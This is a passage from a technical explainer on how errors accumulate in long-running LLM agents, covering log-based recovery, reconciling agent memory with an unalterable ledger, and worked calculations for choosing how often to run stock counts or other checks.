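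Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system in which an append-only log outside the context records every event. If the program running the agent crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. This restores the agent's state, including any mistakes, so it does not reduce the accumulated error. But the log keeps details that compaction would have permanently discarded, and a later correction can use them.

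*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes such corrections for long-term memory. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own notes can distort them. In the paper's example, "I like mild spicy food" turns into "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food". The proposed system keeps the original observations in a ledger that nobody can alter and reconciles the notes with it every N steps. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T steps can reach Tε without reconciliation, but only about Nε with it, plus whatever error the reconciliation leaves.

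This bound covers the worst case, in which all errors point the same way. For independent errors that average zero, the typical total grows with √N instead of N. The proof also assumes that reconciliation leaves only a limited error, which is hard to ensure in practice. Lam and colleagues present a design and hypotheses for testing it, but no experimental results. They acknowledge that a strict check against established facts could reject a legitimate update, such as a user's new address, which is the same problem a fixed baseline has.

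Reconciling accounts is the most familiar reset. If someone counts the stock and enters the result, the error in the agent's stock record is gone. But the agent may already have ordered too much because of the wrong figure, and the company still has to pay for the goods.

| Reset | What it restores | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the context | The text the model works from | Faulty files, sent messages, errors in the handoff |
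| Rebuilding memory from a ledger | The agent's notes | Wrong entries in the ledger, earlier actions based on wrong notes |
| Reconciling accounts or counting stock | The recorded balance | Money spent, goods ordered, altered records elsewhere |

Setting an overspend counter back to zero every month therefore keeps the monthly figure bounded but doesn't reset spending. The total for the whole run is still a random walk with standard deviation σ√T.

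### Choosing a reset interval

When a check removes the error, its timing depends on the largest error the operator can accept, how quickly errors build up and what a check costs. Suppose an agent's stock record changes by a random error with σ = 1 item per step, the error should stay within L = 30 items, and a $2 stock count resets the error to zero.

If the error may exceed the limit at the end of no more than 5% of intervals, the interval n can be at most

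n = (L/(1.96σ))² = 234 steps.

If the walk may cross the limit at any point in no more than 5% of intervals, the factor 1.96 becomes 2.24, as for the flat alarm limit in the previous section. But a run of 10,000 steps contains many intervals, and the walk could cross the limit in any of them. Keeping the risk for the whole run to 5% therefore requires much more frequent counts (own calculation, by the normal approximation).

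| Requirement | Longest interval | Counts in 10,000 steps | Cost of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of intervals end outside the limit | 234 steps | 43 | $86 |
| 5% of intervals cross the limit at any point | 179 steps | 56 | $112 |
| 5% of whole runs cross the limit at any point | 63 steps | 159 | $318 |

Errors within the limit may also cost money. Let c be the cost of a check, and suppose that an error of e items costs he² per step. Since the squared error averages about σ²n/2 over an interval, the total cost per step is

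c/n + hσ²n/2,

which is lowest at n = √(2c/h)/σ. If an error of 10 items costs 4 cents per step, then h = $0.0004 and the cheapest interval is 100 steps. Counts and errors then cost $200 each over 10,000 steps. Moving to 63 or 179 steps raises the total by only 11% or 17%, so a rough estimate of h is good enough. The operator should use the cheapest interval unless the error limit requires a shorter one (own calculation).

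An inaccurate count uses up part of the permitted error. If counting errors have a standard deviation of 10 items, the first interval in the table shrinks from 234 to 134 steps. If the standard deviation is more than about 15, no interval is short enough, and the operator needs a better way of counting (own calculation).

The operator should record the size of every correction. If the corrections average zero and the counts are accurate, their mean square divided by n estimates σ², and the operator can adjust the interval accordingly. If they do not average zero, the agent drifts systematically, and finding the cause is better than counting more often. With 100 corrections at intervals of 100 steps, the standard error of the estimated drift is 0.01 items per step (own calculation).

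When a better model halves σ, the error limit allows an interval four times as long, but the cheapest interval only doubles. Anthropic also checked less often as its models improved. Its testing agent checked the work after every stage with Claude Opus 4.5, but only at the end of a run with the more capable Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the check worth its cost only for tasks the model could not do reliably alone.
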